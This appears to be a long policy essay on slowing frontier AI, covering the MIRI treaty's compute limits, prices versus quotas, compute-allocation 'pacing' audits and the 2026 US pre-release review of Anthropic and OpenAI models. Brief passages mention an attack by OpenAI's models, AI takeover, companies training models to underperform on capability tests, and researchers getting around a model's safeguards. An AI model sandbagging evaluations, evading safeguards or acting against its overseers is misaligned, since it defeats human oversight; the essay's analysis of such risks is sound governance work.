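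Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that nobody should be very confident either way. Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think people are to lose control of AI. They doubt that a single project would reduce this danger much, and they put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who puts it much higher, perhaps because of the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it would slow down.

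Forethought's proposal for an international project reaches a different tentative conclusion, partly because several democracies would be watching one another. Each founding country could switch off the project's data centres, and no country would hold a complete copy of a model. This answers some of the worry about power but adds bureaucracy. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely than before to solve the safety problem.

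### A company with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom proposes spreading control through ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them, with a possible cap of about 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some say, which might make their governments less inclined to race or to attack the project. Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because company law and property rights already exist and people know how to enforce them.

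He argues that it would also be fairer than an American state project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. It would be about 0.96 for a project that Americans owned equally, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership that followed the present distribution of shares. The difference is small, both outcomes are very unequal, and most poor people would own nothing under either.

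The promise not to nationalize is the weak point. A government would be more tempted to seize a company the more it was worth and the more national security depended on it. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and letting a group of governments jointly shut them down if the host broke that promise. The United States seems very unlikely to accept this for a technology its defence relied on.

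Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but for the discovery argument the number of companies matters more than who owns the shares. A sole company could pause without losing its lead to a domestic rival. But its shareholders would have no other laboratory's results to judge its research against, and if the government had suppressed its competitors, its share price would partly reflect how long people expected that protection to last. Having several companies would preserve independent attempts, but each company would again have to worry that the others would continue if it stopped.

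## A treaty limit on training compute

A treaty that only limited the size of training runs would leave most research choices to developers, whereas a government running a single AI project would have to make those choices itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty built around such a limit. Its staff fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this might take decades.

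### The MIRI draft

The draft sets its limits by the number of operations in a training run.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restrictions |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

The main limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but the lower limit on further training would stop developers from improving them much.

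Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so somebody with an unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main limit. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

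An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries outside the coalition would generally be unable to buy AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a site where someone was trying to build superintelligence.

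Scher and colleagues admit that under the treaty the world would give up useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and a government could abuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

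### Whether a ban repeats the planners' error

In a September 2026 City Journal article, Adam Thierer argued that proposals such as moratoria enforced by global treaties repeat the old planners' error of treating society as a mathematical problem that experts could solve. He thinks people make the same assumption when they want governments to guarantee "alignment", meaning that AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. In his view, nobody can compute the right values, so the authority would impose its own and decide for everyone which risks are acceptable. He cites Hayek, who warned against "the pretence of knowledge" in his 1974 Nobel lecture.

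*The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence*, a journal article replying to Acemoglu, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the global AI production chain has too many interdependent parts for a central regulator to understand, and that competition reduces the risks better. But a complicated chain can still have a few points where an inspector can count what passes through. The MIRI draft relies on this, since few companies design and make advanced AI chips.

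Thierer's argument is strong against an authority that wants to define good values for every AI system, but weaker against a limit on training runs. An authority that only prohibits one use of a resource doesn't have to find the best use, as Gosplan did. Acemoglu notes that people spent decades using Hayek's argument to reject all kinds of regulation, including rules on the release of new products. But the claim that planners cannot allocate everything well doesn't by itself show that regulators cannot forbid anything sensibly.

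British speed limits show that a crude number can work. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), recounts their history in *The red flag (not that one)*. Britain abolished its widely ignored limit of 20 miles per hour in 1931. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934, so the next year the government introduced a limit of 30 in built-up areas, which the police enforced. Road deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. The government did not need to work out what any driver's journey was worth. But it could see from the number of deaths that having no limit was a mistake, and a coalition trying to prevent extinction could not wait for such a count.

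The MIRI draft also contains rules that require much more knowledge than a speed limit does. Its technical body would decide which training methods belong on the approved list. It could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests from the main limit, but would first have to judge that they were safe. The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips.

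Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but consider it necessary, because better methods would make models more capable even with compute fixed. They seem right, which weakens the reply to Thierer. The compute limit is simple to apply, but it stays effective only if officials also ban research, which is much harder to enforce. They would have to distinguish an experiment that improves medical diagnosis from one that improves models in general, and outsiders may be unable to do that. Inspectors might interview and keep track of the about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

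Thierer's question about whose values count would also apply when the coalition wanted to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a consensus that alignment methods work, so somebody would have to decide what counts as working.

### Setting the number

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set the compute limit below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 methods, as a safety margin in case those methods improved.

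The larger the margin, the more people give up, and this loss is even harder to estimate than the danger. Nobody can list the medicines or software that the forbidden models would have helped to create, and the ban would prevent the attempts that might reveal them. Developers could offer estimates, but they would gain by exaggerating them. People could still use existing models and find new uses for them, which would reduce the loss.

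Permission to run existing models has become riskier since MIRI published the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which would be more intrusive. Models now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. A coalition formed today might therefore need controls on use from the start, which counting training operations would not provide.

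### A limit or a price

A coalition could instead charge developers for each operation and let them decide how much to train. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman worked out when a regulator should fix an amount and when it should fix a price. The two would give the same result if the regulator knew everything, but it does not know exactly what restraint will cost, a point for which Weitzman cites Hayek's 1945 essay. The regulator can therefore know how much restraint it will get, by setting a limit, or roughly what the last unit of restraint will cost, by setting a price, but not both.

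Let *q* be restraint, the amount of compute that developers give up. *B* is the benefit of that restraint in reduced danger, and *C* is its cost. The benefit of one more unit falls as restraint increases, at a rate *B*″, which is therefore negative. The cost of one more unit rises at a rate *C*″. The variance of the regulator's error about that cost is σ². The advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately:

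Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Suppose that *C*″ is 1 and that one more unit of restraint is equally likely to cost 2 more or 2 less than the regulator expects, so that σ² is 4. Under a limit, developers give up the same amount of compute in both cases. Under a price, they give up 2 units less when restraint is expensive and 2 units more when it is cheap, which saves them 2 on average. But the extra danger when they give up less outweighs the extra safety when they give up more, by an amount that depends on *B*″.

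| | Steep risk (*B*″ = −3) | Gradual risk (*B*″ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving to developers | 2 | 2 |
| Average loss of safety | 6 | 1 |
| Advantage of a price | −4 | +1 |
| Better choice | Limit | Price |

Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might be efficient, but it would be disastrous if too few aircraft came. People who think AI will become uncontrollable soon after it passes some level of ability see a similar risk in AI, so for them the formula favours a limit. For people who worry mainly about harms that grow steadily with the amount of AI, such as fraud, it favours a price.

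Even if disaster strikes once training passes some level, a limit is not always better than a price, because nobody knows where that level is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 units. Each unit in that range then adds a 10% chance of disaster, so expected harm rises in a straight line, *B*″ is 0, and a price is better. Scher and colleagues could answer that if the disaster is extinction, nobody should enter the range at all. The best amount of training is then 10 units, where the line begins to rise. A limit is better there because a small excess does great harm while a small shortfall adds no safety, but this answer requires some idea of where the range begins.

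Weitzman also found that uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect the choice between a price and a limit, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost. For AI the two are probably related. If large training runs turn out to produce more capable models than expected, giving them up costs more and probably also prevents more harm. A price would then lead developers to train more just when restraint is more valuable. In the gradual case above, suppose that the benefit of restraint is 0.5 higher than expected whenever its cost is 2 higher, and 0.5 lower whenever its cost is 2 lower. The price's advantage of 1 then disappears. If the connection is any stronger, the limit is better even in the gradual case.

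### Tradable permits

A regulator can also fix the total amount and let firms trade shares in it, an arrangement Weitzman discussed in a footnote. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes this for large training runs. The regulator would cap the compute available for such runs in each period, and developers would need permits, which they could buy from one another. The regulator would not have to know which developer had the best use for the compute. The permit price would also show how much developers would pay to train more, which is part of what society gives up under the cap, but it would not reflect benefits that developers cannot charge for.

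Christoph points to the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. A regulator that issued too many permits for AI training might not get a second chance if the risk is steep.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the danger from compute can depend on how much goes into a single model. If ten developers each have permits for 10²⁴ operations and one buys the others' permits, it can train a model with 10²⁵, which may be much more dangerous than ten small ones. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed amounts can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A coalition worried about the largest models would therefore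 still need a limit on each training run. With only a few bidders, it would also have to stop a rich laboratory from buying permits just to keep its rivals from training.

Christoph would adjust the number of permits for risk. A run of 10 units might need 8 permits if independent evaluators thought the developer's safeguards were strong, and 15 if they thought them weak. This would reward developers for investing in safety, but also for impressing the evaluators. It would also require judgements about individual developers, which a simple count of operations avoids.

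Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, favour scarce permits as a way to reward efficiency, because the race for scale has shut out academics and smaller companies and used a great deal of energy. Rewarding efficiency could weaken a treaty against superintelligence, because a cap on operations restrains developers less as they achieve more with each operation. A tax on operations has the same weakness. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI output instead, points out that if a company needs only half as many operations to produce the same text, its tax bill halves although the economic effect is unchanged.

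### Why the same number allows more each year

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, training that needed 16 H100s at the start would need about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally wrong and perhaps impossible. The research ban is supposed to prevent this. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

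Total training compute has also become a worse guide to a model's ability, for reasons Epoch AI set out in a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, developers used 90–99% of training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They have since learned to get large improvements from reasoning training, which comes afterwards and teaches a model to work through problems. Training OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than training GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Yet with reasoning training and more time to think, the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%.

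MIRI's separate limit on further training partly addresses this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% through reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as training its base model. For a base model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth is 6 × 10²³, or six times what the draft allows. But if the compute needed for reasoning training also fell to a third each year, the same improvement would be legal within two years.

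Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The usual counts of training compute include only the student's training. Under the MIRI draft, the many large models that already exist could serve as teachers, unless the technical body kept distillation off its list of approved methods. Excluding distillation would still not cover improvements that need no training. Epoch AI notes that a model with access to web search and programming tools can do far more than the same model without them.

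Even an honest developer may be unsure what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported a cost of less than $6 million but left out the cost of the stronger model used to train it. A developer may also be unsure whether to count discarded attempts. If a laboratory trains five versions of a model with 4 × 10²³ operations each and keeps the best, the total is 2 × 10²⁴ if the discarded versions count and 4 × 10²³ if they don't, and only the lower figure is under MIRI's limit.

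Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute a project used and requiring itemized reports. They would exempt work that only reduces risks, so that developers do not avoid it. Because this gives developers a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research, they want auditors to be able to check each claim. They would also exempt models that other people have released openly. But a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about the previous six months.

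Compute is still a good enough measure for deciding which models to examine. Epoch AI points out that developers decide roughly how much to use before they start training, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most. Compute is less suitable for a ban meant to keep every model below a certain level of ability.

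### Revising the limit

Casper and colleagues think regulators should review their thresholds every three to six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts give each new model a broad set of tests. If a model reached a given score with half the compute that the previous best had needed, they could halve the limit. The MIRI draft provides for similar tests on models trained legally within its limits. But such tests can measure only the progress that developers disclose. A laboratory that secretly found a method that needed much less compute would have good reason not to use it in a run that inspectors were watching.

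The coalition's consensus rule makes the limits harder to revise. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against pressure to relax them. But if the research ban failed to slow progress, an unchanged limit would in effect become looser every year, and the country that expected to gain most from this could block every reduction.

The treaty could reverse this by lowering the limit by two thirds each year unless both countries agreed to keep it. Everyone would know the schedule in advance, as Hayek wanted for general rules, and a disagreement would no longer loosen the limit. If the research ban worked, however, the automatic cuts would soon forbid harmless training, and either country could keep the cuts going by withholding its agreement. The schedule would also be too slow for a jump as large as the transformer, so the director would still need emergency powers and a way to detect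 the jump.

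## Rules on how companies divide their compute

MIRI's treaty would need two rival governments to agree on a ban. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by frontier lab employees in July 2026, makes a much milder request. It asks the US to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which means controlling how fast companies use AI to build better AI. The signers wanted the tools ready in advance because nobody can currently slow everyone at once, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

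The letter's signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first day, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger, and asked what good security measures and oversight would do once AI was rapidly improving itself. Leicht's more practical complaint, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is that nobody knows what pacing means. This lets opponents attack plans that supporters don't hold, and lets supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

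The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that each company should have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why a limit on training runs would not be enough. If companies kept experimenting while they waited for permission to train, they would accumulate better methods, and capabilities would jump when the next run went ahead. A rule on shares of compute would also restrict those experiments.

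### Dean and Larsen's proposal

An authority that wants to enforce such shares has to find out what they are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the following procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, including the chip-hours it used, who started it, and the model or data involved. For research jobs, the log also shows which AI agent started the job and which other jobs it started in turn.
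2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. AI classifiers and employees sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else.
4. The company estimates how much compute was idle, for example because chips were broken, held in reserve or newly installed.
5. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the shares, its methods, its estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random.
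6. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% includes 2% that the company spent on answering customers but then used for training. The starting point is plausible, because Epoch AI estimated from second-hand reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for running finished models, in a period when its expenses totalled $9.7 billion. Research of all kinds therefore took about 60% of the compute spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*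 includes its own account of how it allocates compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check that account.

The ratio used to convert different chips into a common unit can change the share of compute that counts as research. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 100,000 H100s. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 75%. This is a small version of Mises's problem of adding up unlike capital goods. Market prices help to solve it here, because an auditor can compare the company's ratio with the rental prices of the two chips.

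The random sample of projects is a safeguard that takes little work. If 10% of the compute in the exempt research category really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. But readers would also have to recognize it, and if they could spot only one mislabelled project in five from its description, the chance of catching any would fall to 45%.

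Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under pressure would look for ways around it. They argue that further measures could limit error to about 6% even then. How reassuring this is depends on whether the 6% is a share of all the company's compute or only of the compute it reports for capabilities research. If a company reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research, the true share could be as high as 21% on the first reading, but no more than about 16% on the second.

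In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) use a cap of 15% as their example. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. A purely American rule might not last much longer anyway, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

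### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it does anything to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary does not matter much, as long as a company cannot use exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

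Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that restricting the activities a definition covers must slow progress substantially, even after companies redesign or rename their work to escape it, and that experts must mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but they reject this very simple definition because they want companies to have compute left for safety research and for giving the public access to models. Their own, more complicated definition errs towards counting work as capabilities research in doubtful cases and largely ignores work that needs little compute.

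Erring toward a strict definition can discourage good safety research. Suppose a laboratory has an idea for making its models more honest that would also make them somewhat better at research. Under the strict definition, the experiment has to compete for the capped 20% with experiments that would improve capabilities much more, so a company worried about its rivals may drop it. Safety research that doesn't make models more useful would be exempt, but some of the best safety research does. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots commercially successful.

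The lenient alternative is to exempt any work with a safety purpose. Companies would then have a reason to attach a safety question to every experiment, and the auditor would have to judge which purpose was the real one. Often there would be no right answer, because even the researchers might not know what a result was good for until they had it.

A company can also move work outside the audit. It could pay another firm to generate training data and buy the data back, so that the computing is recorded as the other firm serving a customer. It could also stockpile data while training is restricted. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the log would show how much text was processed but not what it was about. Dean and Larsen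 warn that outside compute and misclassification can distort the figures even if nobody lies. For example, a researcher who believes she is doing product development will label her work that way.

Ignoring work that uses little compute is reasonable if discoveries come roughly in proportion to compute. That may be true of most improvements, but an important idea can start with a small experiment, which neither the log nor the cap would do much to stop.

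### Quotas inside a market economy

If a rule requires companies to devote a share of their compute to safety research, a company could meet it with experiments that teach nobody anything, because the share is measured in chip-hours. Soviet steelworks similarly met quotas that Gosplan measured in tonnes by making shapes nobody needed. The company also makes the initial decision about which category its work belongs to, because it knows that work best. The auditor can overrule it, but has to rely mainly on the company's own records.

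In other respects, the auditor has a much easier job than Gosplan did. The auditor watches only a handful of companies and counts one input. Gosplan asked factories what they would need and what they could produce, which nobody could check in advance, whereas an auditor of compute asks what a set of chips did over the past two weeks, and chips leave records of that.

Prices and rivalry also remain, so the calculation problem hardly arises. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute available to customers grows more than two and a half times, so the price of using a model would probably fall, and people might find uses for it that had been too expensive. Each company would run fewer experiments, but it would still choose which ones to run within its 20%, and a rival could still show when it had chosen badly.

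Someone still has to choose the percentage. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% for capabilities research, Lifland uses a cap of 10% as an example, and Dean and Larsen use 15% and 20%. Nobody knows the right pace, so none of these figures is based on it. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares in response. Lange's board would have adjusted prices in a similar way, by watching for shortages. But the government would rely on test scores, and a company that wanted a looser cap could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

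A percentage cap also becomes looser as a company grows. If a company's compute kept growing as fast as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2024 and 2025, then after about 13 months 20% of its compute would equal 66% of what it had at the start. Its researchers would then have as much compute as before the cap, and probably better models to help them, though the company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap.

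A percentage rule would also affect companies unequally. Under the same cap on capabilities research, a company that sells ten times as much to customers is allowed to do ten times as much of that research. A new laboratory with no customers could meet a 70% minimum for serving customers only by giving its services away. A cap on capabilities research would hurt newcomers less, since they could put the rest of their compute into safety or leave it idle. However, the AI Futures Project points out that when one rule applies to every frontier company, it is hard for a government to use it against a company it dislikes. Hayek wanted general rules partly for that reason.

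Perhaps the compute for extra safety research should come from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among these three uses. In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. This comes within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. If Gan is right, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research sooner, and Dean and Larsen would give most of the freed compute to the wrong people. However, Gan's regulator cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline, so the comparison covers only limited slowdowns. The result also depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which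 nobody has measured. Gan finds that committing compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm unless the safety work also advances capabilities, which raises the problem of definition again.

A different rule would restrict which models may help with research, not how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild example, and the AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months. An auditor would have to recognize AI research but, if the rule had no exemptions, would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research. Lifland argues that the auditor would still need a full account of the company's compute, because otherwise the company could run its newest model on chips the auditor did not know about. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as such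 a delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has more effect later.

### Publishing research instead of sorting it

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research without deciding what counts as safety research. Companies could use that share for any research they liked, but they would have to publish the results and most of the code. Suppose a capabilities experiment costs $10 million and is worth $15 million to the company if it keeps the result secret, but only $3 million if rivals can use it too. The company then has no reason to pass the experiment off as safety research. The auditor only has to check that the company published what it had to, which is easier than working out what an experiment was for.

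However, companies would keep their best methods out of the published work, so safety researchers might have to experiment on outdated code, and their findings might not apply to the newest models. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it towards 25% if the arrangement worked. It would also allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design and let researchers appeal to auditors for more secrecy.

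*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the same group published in July 2026 as a recommendation, takes openness much further. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each government regulates its own companies, but the companies have to make all their AI research public. Supporters expect this to make cheating easier to detect, let more people join the debate about safety, and discourage capabilities research by removing the advantage of being first. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States requiring this alone, because Chinese companies would get American methods, though this matters less if they would have stolen them anyway.

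Publication addresses part of the knowledge problem better than reports to an agency do. An agency has to hire people who can understand an experiment, and few people can. If the experiment is public, researchers at rival companies and universities can examine it, including the handful who work on the same problem and would notice that a supposed safety study was really about faster training. They also have a reason to look, because they compete with the company. But publication does not convey hunches that researchers never write down. It also cannot reveal an experiment that a company runs in secret, so someone would still have to account for all the chips.

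Its effect on discovery is harder to predict. Suppose five laboratories each make ten discoveries a year, all different, and keep them secret, so each can use only its own ten. If they had to publish, each might make only three, because most of the reward would be gone, but each could use all fifteen. Progress at each laboratory would slow only if each made fewer than two. The real gain from sharing would be smaller, since laboratories often make the same discovery and already learn from one another's papers and former employees. Still, weakening the incentive to discover might not slow progress, and Plan A needs its other restrictions to do that.

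Some critics of Plan A therefore want the opposite policy of limiting advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with China and the United States inspecting each other's laboratories. They point out that Google published the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If somebody published a method that made very powerful AI possible on modest hardware, they argue, controlling large data centres would not contain it. Defenders of Plan A reply that under secrecy both governments would still have the method and could secretly use it, while the public would be less able to check companies' safety claims. Neither side has a good answer to the other's main worry, since secrecy seems to protect better against a sudden breakthrough and openness seems to protect better against a government or company that cheats.

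Critics also doubt that more evidence would produce agreement about what to do. Experts can already read much of the same research, yet Soares says some see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilization and others put it above 90%. Hayek's users of tin could respond to a higher price without knowing why it had risen, but a regulator can't decide whether to tighten the cap just by reading a published experiment on a model's honesty. Somebody has to judge how far the result applies to a more capable model that does not exist yet.

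### Slowing down only when the risk is high

A fixed share applies whether or not the research is dangerous at the time. The AI Futures Project would ideally replace it with a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below about 1% a month. It could choose how, for example by using a less efficient but safer training method. This limit is still extremely lax, because three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months.

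This version needs much more knowledge than a compute cap. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against a long record of flights, but nobody can check an estimate of 1% a month for an event that can happen only once. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that bias would be hard to prove because each estimate would be a matter of judgement. It considers compute shares cruder but harder to corrupt.

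IFP also calls the term "pacing" vague. Its own rule would give companies a reason to shift compute only after their automated research had crossed a risk threshold, so AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP hopes people who disagree about the future could accept the same threshold, since those who expect no dangerous acceleration would expect the rule never to take effect.

This reduces the harm from acting too early. It also means somebody has to recognize when a company has crossed the threshold, and the company will usually know first. The available measurements sometimes conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A rule based on the speed of progress might have applied that summer under Anthropic's tests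 but not under Epoch AI's.

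## The United States as gatekeeper for new models in 2026

Since June 2026 the US government has decided when two leading developers could offer their newest models, and to whom. It has no explicit authority from Congress to do this, and it refuses to publish the rules it follows. Pre-release review is further along than control over how AI companies divide their compute, which nobody has yet imposed.

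### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

President Trump set up the review in an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how high a model must score on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help officials choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorized mandatory licensing.

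Ten days later, well before either task was due, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, that same week. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and The Decoder reports that Amazon and five other companies warned the government. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. At about 5:20 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

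Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners that the government had vetted. The company said the government had requested this. According to RANE (2026), it also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

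Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In its letter, Commerce cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

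Technology policy expert Adam Conner concludes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. That seems right, because although OpenAI's consent was formally voluntary, the company had seen two weeks earlier what happened to a competitor that refused.

### What officials knew on 12 June

Officials learned of the problem from other companies. Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson had expected competing developers to look for faults in one another's systems, and in this case that scrutiny gave the government a warning it might not otherwise have had. But a company that reports a competitor's fault may also gain by exaggerating it. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it sells its own AI services but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Its spokesman told the Washington Examiner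 (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not share the details.

The two sides disagree about how serious the fault was. Officials said the technique unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, however, said that Anthropic had refused to fix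 the problem, according to Tom's Hardware.

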